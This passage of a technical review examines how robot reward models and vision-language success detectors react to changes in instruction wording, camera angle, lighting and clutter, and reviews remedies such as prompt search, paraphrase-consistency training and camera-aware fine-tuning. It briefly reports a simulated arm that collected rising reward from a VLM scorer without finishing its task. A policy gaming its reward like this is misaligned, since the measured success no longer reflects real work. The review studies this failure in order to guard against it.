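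Other models did change their verdicts with the format. GPT-4o accepted 5 of the 18 successes from a combined image and 14 from separate images, and Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 0 to 11. These differences don't isolate the effect of layout, because the prompt wording and run conditions also differed. The sample of 18 runs is also small. In separate matched tests of frame order, image noise and visual style, none of 180 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. RoboRMBench, which has thousands of real recordings, is much stronger evidence that wording matters. GridWM-Judge adds matching failures, which are needed to distinguish a reliable model from one that always gives the same answer.

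Some of the errors arose mainly because the model missed information in the images, which rewording the goal would not supply. In a test on 98 pairs, each made up of a success and a matching failure, GPT-5.4 judged both correctly in 47 per cent of pairs when given images and in 77 per cent when given the simulator's description of the state instead.

### Searching for a wording that works

If scores depend on wording, researchers can search for a wording that gives better scores. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) automates this search with a method called Demo2Reward. The method starts with 3 to 10 expert demonstrations of a task, with each frame labelled by whether the task is complete. It cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the first frame and end at successive frames, so most clips show an unfinished task and the longest ones show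 a finished task.

A VLM called the critic, Qwen3-VL-8B, views five frames from a clip along with the instruction and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure, with sampling turned off. A second VLM, the meta-critic, receives the current instruction, a labelled demonstration, the critic's error rates and five examples that the critic got wrong. It then writes a new instruction. The software tests this on all the clips and keeps it if it improves the objective

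$$O(p) = \mathrm{TNR}(p) + 0.01\,\mathrm{TPR}(p)$$

where *p* is the instruction, TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the critic rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. After 100 rounds, the best instruction stays fixed and the robot starts learning. The critic's weights never change.

The objective penalizes false positives far more than false negatives because a false positive can teach a robot to stop short of the goal. In one experiment, a simulated arm that had to put a nut on a peg learned to collect increasing reward from the VLM without completing the task. But under this weighting, an instruction that makes the critic reject everything scores 1.00, only slightly below the 1.01 for a perfect instruction, so the search can settle on a useless one. The researchers therefore run the search ten times from different starting points, with two sizes of meta-critic,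 and take the best result. Each run takes roughly 1.5 to 4 hours.

The table gives the critic's verdicts on the demonstration clips for four simulated tasks, before and after the search.

| Task | Finished clips accepted | Unfinished clips accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |
| Put a round nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
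| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |

With the same model and images, changing the instruction can change a large share of the verdicts, but it doesn't always make them more accurate overall. On the last two tasks, the critic recognised more successes without accepting any failures. On the first two, it stopped accepting failures but missed many more successes, and for the square nut it recognised only 1 finished clip in 15. If both kinds of error counted equally, the new wording would have been worse for both of those tasks. The figures come from the demonstrations that the search used to choose the wording, so error rates on new recordings are likely to be higher.

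Despite this trade-off, the tuned instructions were better for training robots. Gumbsch and colleagues compared them with the original instructions on two simulated tasks from RoboMimic and four from MetaWorld, and policies learned better on both sets. Success rates on the MetaWorld tasks rose by up to 40 per cent. On one task, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the policy did almost as well as one trained on the simulator's true reward. A real robot arm learning to put a lid on a pot matched the results of training with a true reward. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20 per cent higher than with the original instruction, averaged over three training runs.

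A larger critic, Qwen3-VL-32B, did not substantially improve results on the two tasks where the researchers tried it, and having the critic explain its verdicts made the resulting policies worse. This fits Jeung and colleagues' finding on scale and reasoning, although this study measured what the robot learned rather than how stable the scores were. Lee and colleagues' RoboReward model did not produce meaningful success on the MetaWorld tasks, even when the researchers scaled its output in different ways. They suspect that its training on real recordings transferred poorly to the simulation. Specialised reward models are therefore not useful in every setting, even though they are more stable under rewording.

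### Whether a tuned wording survives a new scene

The tuned instructions add requirements to the originals rather than paraphrasing them. "Push a mug under a coffee machine" became a paragraph that specified a white mug and a red machine, described where the mug must be in the last frame, and required a small green dot near the spout. Some of these details clarify the goal, while others apply only to that scene. The dot is presumably a marker that the simulator draws at the target. A real kitchen would have no dot, so a critic that followed the instruction would reject every attempt there.

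Repeated searches also produced instructions that define success differently. For the task of closing a box with its cover, one instruction requires the cover to be in the robot's grip and on top of the box. Another requires the closed box to be visibly lifted off the table, and a third requires the box to be lifted with a green dot visible on its top. Policies trained with these instructions reached similar success rates, evidently because the conditions occur together often enough in the simulated scene for any of them to serve as a reward. In a different scene, a robot could close the box without lifting it, which would count as a failure under two of the three instructions.

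Some descriptions are even false. Gumbsch and colleagues mention that an instruction may call a blue stick red because the gripper causes the VLM to classify the stick as red. Such a phrase can work well as long as the VLM keeps making the same mistake, but different lighting or a newer version of the VLM could correct it.

The instruction for the real pot seems more likely to transfer. It requires the lid to rest stably on the pot and cover the opening, without the gripper holding it, and a person might list the same conditions in any kitchen. But Gumbsch and colleagues did not test whether it transfers, and they warn that the method could overfit if visual conditions change between the demonstrations and the training. They suggest using demonstrations from several cameras, or penalising instructions that stray too far from the original. Before using a tuned instruction in another room,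 someone could also record a few successes and failures there and compare the critic's errors under the tuned and original wording.

### Training paraphrases to get equal scores

Another approach is to change the model so that paraphrases matter less. The clearest evidence on this comes from text, where Wu and colleagues studied reward models that score a chatbot's response to a prompt. They took pairs of responses, one better than the other, and applied 28 kinds of changes that should leave the better response ahead. One was to paraphrase the prompt and both responses, so that "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" might become "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea". Others added typos, quotation marks or irrelevant text.

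Leading models often switched their preference. In one case, swapping the format of the final answers to maths problems cut a model's accuracy from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent. The model that was most accurate before the changes was no longer the best of its group after 18 of the 28 changes.

The remedy is an extra term in the training loss. Let *x* be the prompt, *y* a response, *s* its correct score and *ỹ* a paraphrase of the response. The model RM learns to minimise the average of

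$$\big(\mathrm{RM}(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(\mathrm{RM}(x,y)-\mathrm{RM}(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong score, and the second penalises a gap between the scores of the response and its paraphrase. Wu and colleagues mostly set *α* to 10. For comparison, they trained another model on the paraphrases as ordinary extra data, with the loss (RM(*x*, *y*) − *s*)² + (RM(*x*, *ỹ*) − *s*)².

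Suppose the correct score is 0.8 and the model gives 0.9 to the original and 0.5 to the paraphrase. The loss with *α* = 10 is 0.01 + 10 × 0.16 = 1.61. If the model gave 0.5 to both, the loss would be only 0.09, even though its score for the original would be further from the correct one. The extra-data loss is instead lower for the unequal scores (0.10) than for the equal ones (0.18). Both losses reach zero only when both scores are 0.8, but during training the equal-score loss will reduce accuracy somewhat in exchange for consistency.

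The measured results show the same trade. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent on the original pairs, then on the changed ones.

| Type of prompt | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Equal-score training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
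| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

Equal-score training roughly halved the drop in accuracy on both kinds of chat prompts. The drop also shrank on safety prompts, but only because the starting accuracy was lower, and the standard model remained more accurate even after the changes. For paraphrases alone, the average drop fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points on chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on safety, but it barely changed on difficult chat and rose from 4.9 to 5.5 on reasoning. Most of the overall gain came from changes the model had never seen in training, such as added text that it was supposed to ignore.

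The steadier reward model was also more useful for choosing responses. Wu and colleagues had a chatbot write 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one that each reward model scored highest. An AI judge preferred the equal-score model's choice to the standard model's in up to 59 per cent of comparisons.

A robot version of the loss would use the video as *y* and the instruction as *x*, and would paraphrase the instruction. Wu and colleagues also tried paraphrasing prompts, but this did worse in preliminary experiments, so they left the prompts unchanged. Errors in the paraphrases would also do more damage in training than in a test. If the training data paired "left of the plate" with "right of the plate" as paraphrases, the extra term would teach the scorer to ignore which side the cup is on.

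## Tests that move the camera

A camera test needs recordings of the same attempt from several angles. A simulator can produce these easily by saving the position of every object at each step and rendering the same moments from each angle. With a real robot, several cameras have to film at once. The model scores each recording under the same instruction, and the tester compares the scores for the same moment. As in the tests of wording, the robot's movements are the same every time.

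The recordings have to be synchronised. If one camera lags by half a second, it may show the arm holding the cup when the other shows the cup released, so the correct scores differ. The tester also has to allow for randomness in the model. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven models that take several camera views at once and treat one as primary. It ran 18 clips twice with identical input, then swapped the primary camera. For all seven models, the swap changed the predicted direction of progress more often than the repeat run did, and agreement with the original run was 10 to 49 percentage points lower.

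Some scorers also compare the attempt with a demonstration, which may come from a different camera. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), this difference in cameras made progress estimates slightly less accurate but still usable.

### Views that hide the outcome

A camera test should also record whether each view shows enough to judge the outcome. Liang, Lin and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,117 videos of real robots, many of which show the same attempt from different cameras. Annotators judged that 715 showed enough to assess the task, 374 showed part of what was needed and 28 showed too little.

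In one successful attempt, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes the drawer. The front camera shows every step, but the wrist camera faces the drawer front and misses the placement. Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose VLM from Anthropic, gave a final progress score of 1.00 from the front view and 0.04 from the wrist view. This doesn't violate invariance as defined earlier, because the wrist view isn't adequate. But a robot that relied on the wrist camera would restart the task, and a data filter that relied on it would discard a good demonstration.

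Liang, Lin and colleagues measured the effect across the benchmark by pairing each of 347 reduced-view videos with a sufficient view of the same attempt. Models had to tell whether progress rose or fell from one second to the next. They were scored by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to rises and falls. Because nine in ten changes in the benchmark are rises, a program that always answers "rising" gets 0.47. The reduced view lowered the score for 24 of 26 models. RynnValue-8B, a robot reward model that estimates the time left until completion, had one of the largest drops, from 0.570 to 0.441.

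### Embeddings that group by camera

The CLIP embeddings in *MARVL* grouped by viewpoint instead of by task. *MARVL* used three viewpoints and plotted the embeddings on a flat map that keeps similar ones close together. An image of a drawer tended to lie closer to images of other tasks from the same camera than to images of drawers from a different camera.

This alone doesn't prove that the reward is unstable. A similarity reward compares the image with the instruction, and two image embeddings can be far apart yet have the same cosine similarity to the instruction embedding. The test described earlier does show instability, because the reward swung each time the camera switched. That test is harsh, though, since a camera on a tripod doesn't change viewpoint. With a fixed camera, part of the swing would become a constant offset, which is harmless if every episode has the same length.

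*MARVL* addresses viewpoint sensitivity by splitting each image's embedding into a scene code, meant to describe the robot and the objects, and a view code, meant to describe the camera. The researchers made the 500 training images by rendering frames from random robot movements from several camera positions, and they labelled each image with its scene and camera.

Two copies of CLIP's image encoder produce the codes, each a list of 512 numbers, and a small decoder network turns a pair of codes back into an image. Suppose the target is scene *i* from camera *m*. The decoder gets the scene code from an image of the same scene taken by another camera, *n*, and the view code from an image of another scene, *j*, taken by camera *m*:

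$$\hat{o}_i^{\,m} = D\big(z_s^{(i,n)},\; z_v^{(j,m)}\big)$$

Here *D* is the decoder, *z*ₛ is a scene code and *z*ᵥ is a view code. To draw the arm correctly, the decoder needs the camera angle from the view code and the arm's position from the scene code, because the view code comes from an image where the arm was somewhere else.

The training loss has four parts. The first penalises differences between the drawing and the real image. The second penalises changes in the drawing when the software swaps in a scene code from another view of the same scene, or a view code from another scene under the same camera. The third pulls together the scene codes of the same scene from two cameras, and the view codes of images from the same camera. Giving every image the same code would reduce this third part to zero, but the decoder could not then draw different scenes. The fourth keeps each scene code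 close to the text embedding of its instruction, since otherwise the code would be useless for a similarity reward.

The researchers first train only the decoder, then train the last four blocks of the encoders as well, and finally increase the weight of the text term. Training takes about two hours. They then discard the decoder and the view encoder, and compute the reward from the scene code.

The new embeddings grouped by task instead of viewpoint. This is a weak test of a reward, because embeddings that distinguished drawers from buttons but not open drawers from closed ones would also group by task. The camera-switching test is more informative, and in it the reward now followed task progress steadily. The researchers also trained robots to press a button and open a drawer under three camera set-ups, and all of them reached high success rates. The policies received the objects' positions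 directly, so the camera could affect them only through the reward.

All of this took place in simulation. The training also assumes that both cameras show the relevant objects. If the arm hides the button from camera *n*, the decoder must still draw it for camera *m*, so the scene encoder learns to guess. Other training methods can also reduce sensitivity to the camera. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026), a second view changed the new model's reward by 3.2 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent for an older model, ReWiND.

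### Seventeen cameras around a table

Tu and colleagues tested the reward model Robometer on four simulated tasks: picking up a cube, pushing a cube, stacking one cube on another and fitting a peg into a hole from the side. Each task had 600 recorded attempts, with 420 for training and 120 for testing. The simulator supplied correct progress labels for successes and attempts that recovered from a mistake. Failed attempts had no progress labels, so the errors below exclude them.

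The training cameras covered a half-circle around the table. Of the 17 test cameras, four stood within that range of angles and eight stood 1 to 61 degrees outside it, four near the edge and four further round. Another four had a narrower field of view than in training, and one was a fixed reference camera.

The original Robometer's mean absolute error varied little across the four groups of cameras, but Kendall's tau, which measures ordering, varied more. For picking up a cube, the error ranged from 0.19 to 0.22 and tau from 0.48 to 0.57. For pushing a cube, the error ranged from 0.23 to 0.26 and tau from 0.45 to 0.59. A tester who looked only at the error would have concluded that the camera hardly mattered. One possible reason for the difference is that most of the error is a bias common to all cameras. If every score is about 0.2 too low, small fluctuations that differ by camera can reverse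 the order of neighbouring moments without changing the average error much.

Tu and colleagues then fine-tuned Robometer separately for each task. Ordinary fine-tuning used only the images, while camera-aware fine-tuning also used the position and lens of each camera. Each table cell gives the mean absolute error first at angles seen in training, then at far angles. When a model uses two cameras, one is the fixed reference camera.

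| Task | Original, one camera | Ordinary fine-tuning, one camera | Ordinary fine-tuning, average of two cameras | Camera-aware, two cameras processed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.202 → 0.194 | 0.107 → 0.099 | 0.107 → 0.101 | 0.033 → 0.034 |
| Push a cube | 0.242 → 0.262 | 0.074 → 0.163 | 0.067 → 0.111 | 0.033 → 0.043 |
| Stack two cubes | 0.284 → 0.295 | 0.140 → 0.135 | 0.145 → 0.143 | 0.046 → 0.045 |
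| Insert a peg | 0.161 → 0.155 | 0.059 → 0.112 | 0.052 → 0.076 | 0.028 → 0.031 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more accurate from every group of cameras, including the far ones. But on the cube-pushing task, its error was more than twice as high from the far angles as from the seen ones, and on the peg task it was nearly twice as high. On the other two tasks, the error was no higher from the far angles. So someone who fine-tunes a scorer with cameras on one side of a table can't assume that its measured accuracy will hold on the other side, or that a test result for one task will apply to another. Tu and colleagues also used errors on these groups of cameras to decide which version of each model to keep, so the far cameras were not entirely new to the models. Only the cameras with a narrower field of view were not used in that choice.

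### Giving the model the position of the camera

Each small patch of an image shows whatever lies along one line through the room, starting at the camera. Camera-aware fine-tuning gives the model that line, called a ray, as six numbers for each patch. Three of them are the ray's direction *d*. The other three are its moment, the cross product of the camera's position *c* with the direction:

$$m = c \times d$$

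Parallel lines can share the same direction, so the moment is needed to tell them apart. Suppose a camera one metre above the table's centre points along the *x*-axis, so *c* = (0, 0, 1) and *d* = (1, 0, 0). The moment is (0, 1, 0). If the camera rises to two metres, *d* stays the same but the moment becomes (0, 2, 0). If the camera slides forward along its line of sight, neither changes, because the ray still lies on the same line.

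The six numbers also help to match patches between cameras. For two rays, the quantity

$$d_1\cdot m_2 + m_1\cdot d_2$$

is zero if the lines meet or are parallel. Take the camera at one metre, and add a side camera at (2, −3, 1) that points along the *y*-axis. Its ray has the direction (0, 1, 0) and the moment (−1, 0, 2), so the sum is −1 + 1 = 0, and the lines do meet, at (2, 0, 1). If someone raises the side camera by half a metre, the sum becomes −0.5. The lines now miss each other, so the two patches can't show the same point on the cup. A sum of zero doesn't prove that they do, because an object may block one of the lines.

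The software adds the rays to the model's representation of each patch. With two cameras, it also adds them to the part of the network that controls how much each patch draws on the others. The original network stays frozen, and training adjusts about 74 million added parameters.

Tu and colleagues report single-camera results for picking up a cube. The rays cut the error by 27 per cent at seen angles, 15 per cent at the edge, 14 per cent at far angles and 21 per cent with the narrower field of view. Scores for the same moment also differed less between cameras, with a standard deviation of 0.034 to 0.048, compared with 0.041 to 0.057 without rays. The rays made the scorer more accurate in all four conditions, but the gain was largest at seen angles, so they gave no particular advantage at new ones.

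### Why averaging cameras can fail

*RMTL* (2026) trains a robot on the mean score from six cameras, which seems an easy remedy for the substantial differences between their scores for the same moment. The mean was smoother over time than any single camera's score, but it could still be wrong.

Tu and colleagues tried averaging scores across cameras, using the original Robometer on 30 attempts to pick up a cube. Scores from the best of the five cameras had a correlation of 0.788 with true progress. Averaging them with scores from the worst camera lowered the correlation to 0.434, and averaging all five cameras gave 0.501.

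If the scores from cameras A and B vary by equal amounts, the correlation of their average with progress is

$$r_{\text{avg}} = \frac{r_A + r_B}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}$$

where *r*_A and *r*_B are each camera's correlation with progress, and ρ is the correlation between the two cameras' scores. Suppose both cameras are as good as the best one and make unrelated errors. Then *r*_A = *r*_B = 0.788 and ρ = 0.788² = 0.62, and the average has a correlation of 0.875. Averaging helps in this case for the same reason that averaging over paraphrases does.

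If camera B's scores were unrelated to progress and to camera A's scores, both *r*_B and ρ would be zero, and the correlation would fall to 0.788/√2 = 0.557. The measured value is 0.434, so the worst camera lowered the correlation more than random numbers with the same spread as the best camera's scores would have. The worst camera's scores may have varied more widely than the best camera's, which would give them more influence on the average, or they may have fallen when the robot was making progress.

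Giving more weight to cameras with a clearer view does not reliably improve the correlation. For the peg task, weights based on visibility gave a correlation of 0.646, compared with 0.743 for equal weights. A camera can show the whole peg but point along the peg's direction of motion, which makes the movement hard to see.

Fine-tuning makes averaging across cameras safer, but averaging still doesn't always help. As the table shows, averaging reduced errors at far angles by about a third compared with one camera for pushing a cube and inserting a peg, but slightly increased them for the other two tasks.

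### Processing the cameras together

Averaging scores from separate images can't recover information that depends on both images at once. Suppose a front camera shows whether the cup lines up with the plate from left to right, and a side camera shows whether it lines up from front to back. The cup is over the plate only if it lines up in both images. A model that receives one image might output 0.6 when the cup lines up in it, because the cup was over the plate in 60 per cent of such cases in training, and 0 when it doesn't. The average is then 0.6 when the cup is over the plate and 0.3 when it lines up in only one image. A model that receives both images can output 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

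Across the four tasks and all groups of cameras, the camera-aware model with joint processing had errors 41 to 69 per cent lower than those from averaging single-camera scores. The researchers made several changes at once, but the steps can be followed separately for the task of picking up a cube. These are the errors for that task at far angles.

| Model | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, average of two cameras | 0.101 |
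| Both cameras in one input, without rays | 0.049 |
| The same, with attention in both directions and longer training | 0.037 |
| The same, with rays | 0.034 |

Putting both cameras in one input accounts for about three-quarters of the total reduction. The next step changes attention, the mechanism by which a network combines information from different parts of its input. Robometer normally lets each part draw only on earlier parts, so if camera A's image comes before camera B's, the network processes A's image without using B's image from the same moment. Tu and colleagues removed this restriction within each moment but still blocked access to later moments. They also stopped each image from drawing on its own progress estimate, so the only estimate it could use from that moment was the other camera's.

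This change accounted for about 18 per cent of the reduction, though the model also trained for twice as many steps. The rays accounted for the remaining 5 per cent. They matter more with a single camera, where there is no other image to resolve an ambiguity. They didn't improve the order of the scores in the two-camera model, where Kendall's tau was 0.891 without them and 0.876 with them.

The attention changes were less dependable on another task, stacking cubes. Allowing attention in both directions raised the error from 0.052 to 0.079, and it fell to 0.045 only after the researchers blocked each image from its own estimate. Every figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

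The test design also partly explains why errors were nearly constant across camera groups. One of the two cameras was always the same reference camera, and a model that processes both images can rely on it when the other view is unfamiliar. The results therefore support adding a fixed camera to a set-up where another one moves, but they are weaker evidence for a room where every camera is in a new place.

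The gain was smaller on a real robot arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera. Tu and colleagues tested three tasks with cups, using 46 held-out demonstrations. Joint processing with rays had an average error of 0.081, compared with 0.103 for averaged scores after ordinary fine-tuning. To check that the models were not just outputting rising numbers, they also played the clips backwards, froze them partway or stepped them back a few frames. The joint model had the lowest error on all three tasks. But the demonstrations contained no failures, and the labels assumed that progress rises evenly with time.

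To use the method in a home or factory, someone would have to measure each camera's position and lens. Nobody has yet established how much an error in those measurements would affect the scores, for example after someone bumps the tripod. Each task also needs its own fine-tuned model, which takes about 3.6 hours to train on one graphics card. Tu and colleagues scored only recordings, so it is still unknown whether a robot would learn better from these rewards.

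Other models that receive several views together give similar results. In *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a reward model judged task completion with 83.9 per cent accuracy from one camera and 92.8 per cent from several. On Liang, Lin and colleagues' real-robot benchmark, Robo-Dopamine models did better with a reduced view plus two other cameras than with a single sufficient view. Part of this gain is artificial, because the models have three camera inputs and the single-camera test put the same image in all three.

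General-purpose VLMs benefit less consistently from extra cameras. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol compared two moments at a time, seeing three camera views together raised its macro-F1 from 0.635 to 0.727 and beat a majority vote over the single cameras. But when it and three other VLMs scored whole videos, the majority vote beat joint input for all four. *CrossView* (2026), a test of reasoning across cameras that includes robotics, also found that leading VLMs struggle to combine views and are particularly poor at picking the most informative camera. So adding a second camera to an off-the-shelf VLM won't necessarily bring the gains that Tu and colleagues obtained through training.

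### Showing that the view is not good enough

When no camera shows the outcome, the best output is a warning, but none of the 27 models and query methods that Liang, Lin and colleagues evaluated could give one. Their benchmark includes 22 views with no evidence of the task. When the researchers showed seven VLMs two moments from such a view and asked whether the later one was closer to the goal or further from it, six of them output "closer" for 55 to 99 per cent of the pairs. This is partly because the prompt allowed only those two answers. When the same VLMs scored whole videos from 0 to 100, their scores hardly changed, which is a sensible response. But a flat score could also mean that the robot has stopped making progress, which calls for different action.

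Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, propose a way to express uncertainty. Their small reward model receives an image from the gripper's camera, an image from another camera and the goal in words, and outputs one score. They trained it on pairs of moments from 24 simulated tasks to give the higher score to the moment with the higher true reward. The gap between two scores then gives a probability that the first state is better:

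$$P(\text{state 0 is better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_0-s_1)/\tau}}$$

The constant τ sets how quickly confidence grows with the gap between two scores, and the researchers fit it to data. If τ is 2, scores of 5 and 1 give a probability of 88 per cent, while scores of 3.2 and 3.0 give 52 per cent. On new pairs, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 4.3 percentage points on average. A more flexible correction reduced this to 0.1 points.

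Krack and colleagues suggest that such probabilities could show when an obstruction makes the score unreliable, but they did not test obstructed views separately. A model that is well calibrated on average can still be overconfident about those views. Suppose the arm hides the object in 2 of every 100 pairs, and the model is 90 per cent confident about those pairs but right only half the time. That 40-point error adds at most 0.8 points to the average error. The researchers also chose the best camera set-up for each task when they tested accuracy on pairs, so that test doesn't show how the model performs with a poor set-up.

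A probability near 50 per cent is also ambiguous, because the cup may be hidden from the camera, or it may be plainly visible and equally far from the plate in both states. The robot should move its arm and look again if the cup is hidden, but otherwise carry on with the task. To distinguish these cases, the scorer needs a separate output for whether the view is adequate. Training that output would require labels like those that Liang, Lin and colleagues' annotators gave each camera.

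## Tests that change lighting, clutter and the look of objects

Testers can change the look of a scene by editing a recording, for instance by darkening every frame or pasting a shape onto the tablecloth, and then scoring it again. They can also change the room itself, with another lamp, more objects on the table or a different cup, and score new attempts.

Editing the images keeps the robot's attempt identical, as in the tests of wording and camera, but the edits are crude. Darkening an image doesn't move the shadows as switching off a lamp would, and a pasted shape casts no shadow on the cup. Changing the room gives realistic images, but the attempts differ and may be harder to judge. In dim light, even a person might not see the gap between a cup and a plate. The robot's policy may also do worse in the changed room and leave more borderline results, such as a cup balanced on the plate's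 rim.

People who judge the same frames can again serve as a control. If a scorer's accuracy falls from 92 per cent in daylight to 74 per cent in a dim room, while human accuracy falls only from 99 to 97 per cent, the scorer is failing to use evidence that the images still contain.

### Early tests of success detectors

Du and colleagues tested their success detector on unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar views. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, on recordings in which people had marked the moment of success. They cut each recording into clips of about seven seconds and reduced each clip to eight frames. They compared the detector with reward models that engineers had designed separately for each setting.

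The language test took place in a simulated house, with instructions written by people, who often described similar tasks in very different words. It included new goals as well as paraphrases. For example, a detector that had learned to judge whether objects stood in a row might have to judge whether they formed a circle. The visual test used a real robot and familiar tasks, but new camera viewpoints and extra objects. The fine-tuned VLM outperformed the purpose-built models under unfamiliar conditions in both tests, but this is a weaker result than giving the same score before and after a change.

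Clutter could also make this detector reject a successful episode. For the robot tasks, an episode counted as a success only if the first clip showed an unfinished task and the last clip a finished one. If a stray object made the first clip look finished, the detector would reject the episode even if it judged the last clip correctly.

Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, tested changes in wording and appearance on the same task, in which a robot sweeps a green cloth to the left side of a table. Luo fine-tuned the VLM MiniGPT-4 on 25 recordings from a dataset made with a UR5 robot arm, labeling the last three images of each recording as successes and five random earlier images as failures. Luo then paraphrased the instruction in eight ways and, separately, applied ten kinds of edits to the test images, including rotation, cropping, blur, noise, added shapes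 and changes in brightness and contrast.

The table also gives the results when Luo trained the detector on 400 recordings from Bridge, a larger dataset covering 24 environments. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so a detector that rejects every recording gets 50 per cent.

| Training data | Test on the cloth task | Balanced accuracy | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
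|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR5 | Original | 95% | 2% | 8% |
| UR5 | Paraphrased instruction | 94% | 0% | 12% |
| UR5 | Edited images | 75% | 0% | 51% |
| Bridge | Original | 52% | 2% | 94% |
| UR5 and Bridge | Original | 90% | 3% | 17% |

The edits affected the detector far more than the paraphrases did. It rejected half of the successes but accepted no failures, possibly because it had learned to accept only images that closely resembled the finished states in its training data. A robot that used it to decide when to stop would often repeat a finished sweep, and a data filter based on it would discard half of the good demonstrations. The errors are less dangerous in reinforcement learning, since the robot would miss rewards it had earned but would rarely receive one for a failure.

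Luo concluded that vision was probably the bottleneck. But the figure for edited images is an average over several kinds of edit. Rotation and cropping resemble a moved camera, brightness changes resemble a change of lighting, and added shapes roughly resemble clutter. Any one of these edits could account for most of the drop. Cropping might even remove the cloth from the picture.

The poor transfer from Bridge to UR5 is harder still to interpret, because the arm, the table, the camera and the task all changed together. Varied training data alone did not prepare the detector for the new table. The detector even performed slightly worse when trained on both Bridge and UR5 recordings than when trained on UR5 recordings alone.

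Later scorers differ from these two. Luo's VLM scored about 50 per cent before fine-tuning, partly because it had trouble giving a yes-or-no answer. More recent VLMs can judge a scene without any robot training. Some specialised models now try to separate the task from its surroundings inside the network, and others compare the scene with pictures of the same task.

### Light and camera angle in one experiment

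*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* presents DiTaR, a reward model that takes the first of these approaches. A frozen video model first turns a five-frame clip into two blocks of numbers, one for the start of the clip and one for what follows. Training then proceeds in two stages.

In the first stage, an encoder produces a small code from the clip, and a decoder reconstructs the later block from the starting block, this code and the instruction. The instruction already provides the goal, such as putting a cup onto a plate, so the limited space in the code should mostly hold what the instruction leaves out, such as the light and the background. In the second stage, the researchers freeze both networks and remove the instruction from the decoder's input. A second encoder has to recover the missing information from the video. DiTaR bases its reward on the second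 encoder's code. The training doesn't guarantee a clean separation, because this code can also include lighting details if they help with the reconstruction.

Another network learns to predict the second code from the preceding frames and the instruction. If *e*ₜ is its error at time *t*, the reward is

$$r_t = e^{-e_t} - e^{-e_{t-4}}$$

A robot therefore earns reward when its movements resemble the expected course of the task more closely than they did four steps earlier. Suppose the error falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The later term is 0.82 and the earlier one is 0.61, so the reward is 0.21. If a dimmer lamp adds 0.1 to both errors, the reward becomes 0.74 − 0.55 = 0.19. A constant disturbance like this shrinks every reward by the same proportion, about a tenth, and does not change their order. If the arm's shadow adds 0.1 to the later error only, the reward falls from 0.21 to 0.13.

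The researchers edited expert videos from the MetaWorld simulator and from real robots, and compared DiTaR with three other methods. ReWiND estimates progress from the video and the instruction. VIPER and Diffusion Reward use video-prediction models and reward the robot when the video matches those models' predictions, so they are not VLMs in the usual sense. Each cell gives the percentage change in reward, first for simulated videos and then for real ones. Only the last three rows show whether the reward rose or fell.

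| Change to the video | DiTaR | ReWiND | VIPER | Diffusion Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera shifted | 24.3 / 4.2 | 59.5 / 60.8 | 44.6 / 10.2 | 42.8 / 32.3 |
| Camera turned by 8° | 28.3 / 4.3 | 55.0 / 30.0 | 40.9 / 16.1 | 44.7 / 34.7 |
| Heavy lighting change | 19.4 / 1.6 | 30.1 / 10.2 | 49.7 / 29.5 | 39.3 / 21.0 |
| Neighbouring frames shuffled | −22.2 / −3.2 | +0.1 / +0.2 | −10.2 / −10.0 | −0.6 / +0.1 |
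| Frames displaced by up to two places | −19.1 / −4.2 | +1.5 / +0.6 | −4.7 / −5.5 | −0.3 / −0.2 |
| Longer chunks shuffled | −28.9 / −7.0 | −15.9 / +19.1 | −9.3 / −11.8 | +0.5 / −1.6 |

Changing the lighting affected the reward less than either camera edit did for every method except VIPER, which reacted most to lighting on both simulated and real video. For ReWiND, the closest of the three rivals to a VLM scorer, the camera shift changed the reward by about 60 per cent on both kinds of video, while the lighting edit changed it by 30 per cent in simulation and 10 per cent on real recordings. But the sizes of the camera and lighting edits can't be compared directly, and a smaller rotation or a darker room could reverse the order. The table therefore can't establish that camera viewpoint matters more than lighting in general.

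The percentages also depend on where each method's scale begins. A reward that falls from 0.5 to 0.4 loses 20 per cent. If the designer had added 1 to every reward, the same fall, from 1.5 to 1.4, would be less than 7 per cent. Comparisons between methods are therefore less certain than comparisons between rows for one method. These differences in scale may also help to explain some extreme values. For example, zooming in by a quarter on a button-pressing task changed VIPER's reward by 314 per cent, ReWiND's by 42 per cent and DiTaR's by 1.4 per cent.

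The tests in the last three rows check whether the reward is stable only because it never changes. Shuffling the frames leaves each image intact but destroys the sequence of the task, so the reward should fall. DiTaR's reward fell in every case, but on the simulated videos it changed about as much under harmless edits (19 to 28 per cent) as under shuffling (19 to 29 per cent). On real videos, shuffling lowered it by 3 to 7 per cent. The two camera edits changed it by a similar amount, about 4 per cent, while changing the lighting moved it by less than 2 per cent.

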